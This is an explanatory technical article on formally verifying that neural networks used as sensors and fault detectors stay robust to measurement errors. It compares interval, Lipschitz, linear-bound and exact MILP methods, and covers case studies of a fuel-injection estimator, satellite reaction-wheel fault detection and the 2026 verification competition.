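Suppose a leak detector takes the last two pressure readings, x₁ (the latest) and x₂, and outputs the size of the change between them. Two ReLU neurons are enough for this:

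output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The readings are 3.1 and 3.0 bar, so the detector outputs 0.1. It raises an alarm when its output exceeds 0.35. The tester wants to prove that errors of up to 0.1 bar in each reading cannot cause a false alarm.

The simplest method calculates an interval for each value in turn:

1. x₁ lies between 3.0 and 3.2, and x₂ between 2.9 and 3.1.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the first neuron's output is between 0 and 0.3.
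3. x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so the second neuron's output is between 0 and 0.1.
4. The sum is at most 0.4.

This bound is above the alarm level, so the method proves nothing. The bound is too high because it assumes that both neurons can reach their highest values together, when one requires rising pressure and the other falling pressure.

A Lipschitz bound uses a number L that is at least as large as the network's steepest slope. The output can change by at most L times the length of the perturbation. One easy way to get L is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change. These factors are 2 for the first layer, 1 for the ReLUs and 1.41 for the final sum, so L is 2.83. The longest perturbation has a length of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141, so the output can rise by at most 0.4, to 0.5. The steepest slope is actually 1.41, which would give a maximum output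 of 0.3, but finding the steepest slope of a large network is hard.

Linear bounds keep track of how the neurons depend on the input. Write c for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Over that range, a straight line lies on or above each ReLU:

first neuron ≤ 0.75c + 0.075, second neuron ≤ −0.25c + 0.075.

Adding these gives an output of at most 0.5c + 0.15, which is 0.3 when c is 0.3. This proves there is no false alarm.

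An exact solver splits the problem into cases by which ReLUs are active. If the first ReLU is active, c is at least 0, the second outputs 0, and the total is c, which is at most 0.3. If the first is inactive, the total is −c, which is at most 0.1. The highest output is therefore exactly 0.3, which occurs when the readings are 3.2 and 2.9. If the alarm level were 0.25, these readings would be a counterexample.

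| Method | Highest output it allows | Proves there is no false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.4 | No |
| Lipschitz bound, layer by layer | 0.5 | No |
| Linear bounds | 0.3 | Yes |
| Exact solver | 0.3 | Yes |

A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, so solvers avoid checking them all. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents each ReLU's state as a 0-or-1 variable and discards whole groups of combinations at once. Branch and bound first calculates a bound that is quick to compute. Only if that bound is inconclusive does it split the problem in two and repeat the process on each half. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best solvers now combine branch and bound with linear bounds and run on graphics processors.

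### Why gain and bias are easier to cover than noise

The leak detector's proof covers a bias of up to 0.1 bar, but its limit of 0.3 is far higher than the output such a bias produces. The bias shifts both readings equally, so the output stays at 0.1. A gain error of 1 per cent changes the output only to 0.099 or 0.101.

To get these tighter results from a solver, the tester can put an extra layer in front of the network that calculates each reading as

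g·xᵢ + b,

where the xᵢ are the recorded values. The solver then has two inputs to vary, g and b, however many readings the window contains. Drift at a constant rate adds one more. A bias that begins partway through the window needs a separate proof for each possible starting step, which means at most 96 proofs for a window of 96 readings.

If only the bias varies, the output of a ReLU network is a series of straight lines that meet wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Its highest value must be at one of these corners or at an end of the range, so a short procedure finds it exactly:

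1. Start at the lowest bias and calculate the output and its slope with respect to b.
2. Find the next value of b at which any ReLU's input reaches zero.
3. Move to that value, record the output and calculate the new slope.
4. Continue to the highest bias and take the largest output.

In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches at most once as the input moves along a straight line. The table shows the largest possible number of linear pieces for such a network with 32 ReLUs.

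| What varies | Parameters | Linear pieces, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of one sensor | 1 | 33 |
| Gain and bias of one sensor | 2 | 529 |
| Gain and bias of three sensors | 6 | 1,149,017 |
| Independent noise in 96 readings | 96 | 4,294,967,296 |

Deeper networks can have more pieces, but they are still far easier to check along a line than in 96 dimensions.

Verification is easier when a perturbation has only one parameter, but less so if the input depends on that parameter nonlinearly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies image classifiers against one camera movement at a time. For one classifier of handwritten digits, 61 per cent of cases were provably robust to every roll angle up to 5 degrees, but only 5 per cent to every pitch angle in the same range. For a larger network on colour photographs, the verifier ran out of time in 50 cases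 when the camera turned sideways.

Replacing one parameter with a separate range for every input makes the problem easier to state, but it adds perturbations that cannot occur. A benchmark in the solver competition replaces camera movements with a range for each of 5,376 pixel values. It covers only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the tester must choose a cutoff. Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths (2021), in *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators*, do this for a fault detector that predicts the next sensor reading from earlier ones. They choose a region that contains each reading's noise with probability p and bound the prediction for all noise within it. If the detector uses m readings, including the new one, its false alarm rate is at most 1 − pᵐ. With 97 readings and p = 0.99, this bound is 62 per cent, which is too high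 to be useful. Lowering it to 1 per cent requires a p of about 0.9999, so the region must include errors of up to 3.9 standard deviations in every reading.

The proof must then cover the case where all these errors have the same sign, although independent errors largely cancel in a network that averages its readings. For independent noise, sampling gives a more realistic answer than a proof.

### A fuel-injection sensor

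Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compared sampling, searching and proving on the same network in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, an early application to a real sensor problem. They trained the network to estimate how much fuel enters an engine. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. It has only 32 hidden ReLUs because it must run on an engine controller.

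Wong and colleagues allowed errors of up to 1 per cent in each reading of the first sensor and 0.1 per cent in each reading of the second, based on the noise they had observed. The table gives the mean relative error, in per cent, on 1,000 test recordings.

| | Standard training | Training with noise | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 6.61 | 6.79 | 10.78 |
| Random noise | 8.76 | 7.86 | 10.89 |
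| Worst noise found by a gradient search | 43.88 | 33.38 | 16.40 |
| Exact worst case (MILP) | 45.63 | 35.07 | 16.51 |
| Faster, looser bound | 50.09 | 40.29 | 16.84 |

Random noise raised the standard network's error by about a third, while the worst noise of the same size raised it almost sevenfold. The search came close to the exact worst case, but confirming this required the solver. Although 32 ReLUs have more than four billion on-off combinations, the exact calculation took only 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 recordings, or about one second each.

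Robust training uses the looser bound. For each training example, it calculates the lowest and highest outputs that the noise could cause, then reduces the larger of the two squared errors. The resulting network's mean error on the test recordings is guaranteed to be at most 16.51 per cent.

The network with that guarantee is less accurate if the sensor's noise is random. Its error on noisy input is 10.89 per cent, compared with 8.76 for the standard network, so the standard network is the better choice for an engineer who expects only random noise. The guarantee is more valuable if errors can be systematic. A constant offset of 1 per cent, for example, lies within the proven set, but random noise almost never resembles it. The table has no result for such an offset alone, though a test would have been easy to add because the offset has only one parameter.

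Wong and colleagues reduced the loss of clean accuracy by requiring robustness only where it mattered most, at injection quantities between 60 and 100 per cent of the maximum. In this range, the new network had a clean error of about 3 per cent and a guaranteed limit of 10.69 per cent on its error under perturbation, compared with 2.7 and 17.78 per cent for the standard network.

### A satellite's reaction wheels

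Often the network is only the last step of a longer calculation. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that detects faults in reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by changing speed. Rising friction can be a sign that a wheel is about to fail. The program comes from a project of the technology company Thales and the Swedish university KTH. Ordinary software estimates the friction from the wheel's speed and torque, then builds histograms of how the friction changes. Two networks, one for each of two faults, sort the histograms into three urgency levels. Each network has ten hidden ReLUs.

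A solver can check the networks, but no tool that the team knew of could analyse the software before them. Longuet and colleagues therefore approximated its effect:

1. Take a recording that the program classifies correctly and perturb it ten times.
2. Run the software on each copy to obtain ten histograms.
3. For every bar of the histogram, take the lowest and highest values among the ten.
4. Use the solver Marabou to check whether every histogram between these limits receives the original class.

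The region between the limits, called the envelope, can include histograms that the perturbation cannot produce and omit ones that it can. Suppose a histogram has two bars that must add up to 1, and one copy gives 0.3 and 0.7 while another gives 0.5 and 0.5. The envelope then runs from 0.3 to 0.5 for the first bar and from 0.5 to 0.7 for the second. It includes 0.3 and 0.5, which no recording could produce because they add up to 0.8. A further copy might give 0.6 and 0.4, which lies outside the envelope. A counterexample may therefore be impossible in practice, and a real failure may lie outside the region that the proof covers. The proof is valid for the network on the envelope but does not extend to the whole program.

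Using 100 copies instead of ten widened the envelope by only about 2 per cent and took nine times as long. Ten copies therefore seem enough for typical noise, but even 100 give little information about rare cases.

#### Results in per cent and in decibels

Longuet and colleagues tested random noise, a linear trend, missing data and amplitude scaling. The networks were more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian noise, and least robust to Poisson noise. Adding a linear trend had little effect, and for most classes removing up to half of the data also had little effect. Scaling the amplitude by more than 2 per cent strongly affected the classification, although most of the errors were about how urgent a fault was, not whether there was one.

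Longuet and colleagues tested noise and trends only down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, but scaling down to 20 dB, or 10 per cent. By the earlier formula for gain errors, even 2 per cent scaling has a ratio of 34 dB, so it is stronger than any noise or trend they tested. They chose both limits because the classifier always failed beyond them, which suggests that, at equal power, it tolerates scaling better than noise or trends. The results therefore do not show that scaling is the most dangerous perturbation. Missing data has no signal-to-noise ratio, so it cannot be ranked this way.

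Scaling might also be the easiest perturbation to cover exactly. If the software divides the recording into the same segments as before, 2 per cent scaling makes every change in friction 2 per cent larger. The histogram then differs only when one of these changes moves into the next bar, so a tester could list all such moves and check each resulting histogram.

#### Guarantees without an envelope

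The team also looked for conditions on a histogram that guarantee its class. They found such conditions for the absence of the first fault and for its lowest and highest urgency levels, but not for its middle level or for the second fault. The conditions for the lowest level exclude 11 per cent of that level's correctly classified recordings, and those for the highest exclude none.

These guarantees avoid the envelope problem because an installed program could check each new histogram directly against the conditions. However, the network's guaranteed answer may still be wrong.

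A solver proves that a network is robust to noise only if it checks the whole range of noisy inputs. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues also used Marabou, on a network that parks a simulated car. They ran it on 1,000 random noise draws at each noise level and counted how often the network chose a dangerous action. Each run covered one fixed input, so the result was a sampled failure rate, which they could also have got by running the network alone. They leave proofs over ranges of inputs to future work.

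### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers

The published standard on such proofs is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. It says that statistics can also demonstrate robustness, but it uses the word "proving" only for formal analysis and treats the two approaches as complementary.

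The standard describes four kinds of property: stability, sensitivity, relevance (which inputs matter most) and reachability. Anyone who claims stability must state the input set, the output set and the expected property. To compare two networks fairly, the tester must use the same task, input set and objective for both.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes local properties, which hold around one recorded input, from global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. The fuel-injection guarantee is local. It covers every allowed error in 1,000 recordings, but the owner still has to rely on statistics to conclude that the model will behave similarly on the next recording.

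### How large a network solvers can handle

The main track of the 2026 solver competition had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of them. The table shows its results on five sets of problems.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
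| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Classifying photographs (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify, partly because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The organisers had also removed the easy cases from the transformer problems. The winner solved only 38 of the 60 problems in another set, which its designer chose to be hard.

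The first row is the most relevant to sensor errors, since these networks estimate a part's remaining life from a time series of sensor readings. Seven solvers answered all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. But in the robustness questions, only 2 to 16 of the readings change, by 5 to 40 per cent. This resembles a few spikes more than noise throughout the window, so the results do not show that solvers could handle such noise.

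Solvers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner, 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT. Another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but almost none of those problems has a known counterexample, so false proofs would be hard to detect. The runner-up, vibecheck, had no incorrect answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

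Rounding causes some disagreements. Many solvers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the installed network rounds after every operation. A proof that the output stays just below a limit may therefore not hold on the real device, especially if it uses 8-bit numbers. It is safer to prove a slightly stricter limit and to run a second solver. The organisers want solvers to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check.

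### Proofs for closed loops

In a feedback loop, the solver must track the errors over many steps. Suppose the pressure loop with K = 0.5 starts with a deviation x of at most 1 bar from its target, and the sensor error e never exceeds 0.1 bar. The next deviation is 0.5x − 0.5e, so it is at most 0.55 bar after one step and 0.33 bar after two.

Simple intervals, by contrast, make this stable loop appear unstable. The command lies between −0.55 and 0.55 bar, and adding it to a deviation between −1 and 1 gives a range of ±1.55 after one step and ±2.38 after two. The calculation ignores that the command always opposes the deviation. Solvers for closed loops therefore need to track this dependence, and even then their bounds tend to widen with time.

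A second approach is to find a set of states that the loop can never leave. If the deviation is at most 0.1 bar, then at the next step it is at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 bar. Checking this single step therefore proves that a deviation that starts within 0.1 bar stays there indefinitely, for any sensor error within the limit, including a constant bias. The certified stability margins described earlier rely on a similar one-step condition.

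Current solvers can check such conditions for small systems. One set in the competition contains 12 safety certificates for common control tasks with two to six state variables. The winner proved six and found counterexamples to the other six. Another set concerns the stability of a simulated quadcopter whose controller is a neural network. The two best solvers solved all 80 problems, while the next best solved nine. The network has only 275 parameters, and a small network also approximates the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

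The safety certificates cover all states within a range but not sensor errors. A tester could include these errors by adding a gain and a bias for each reading as inputs. With six readings, this would raise the number of inputs from 6 to 18. Independent noise would instead add six inputs at every step, which would be many more over a long flight.
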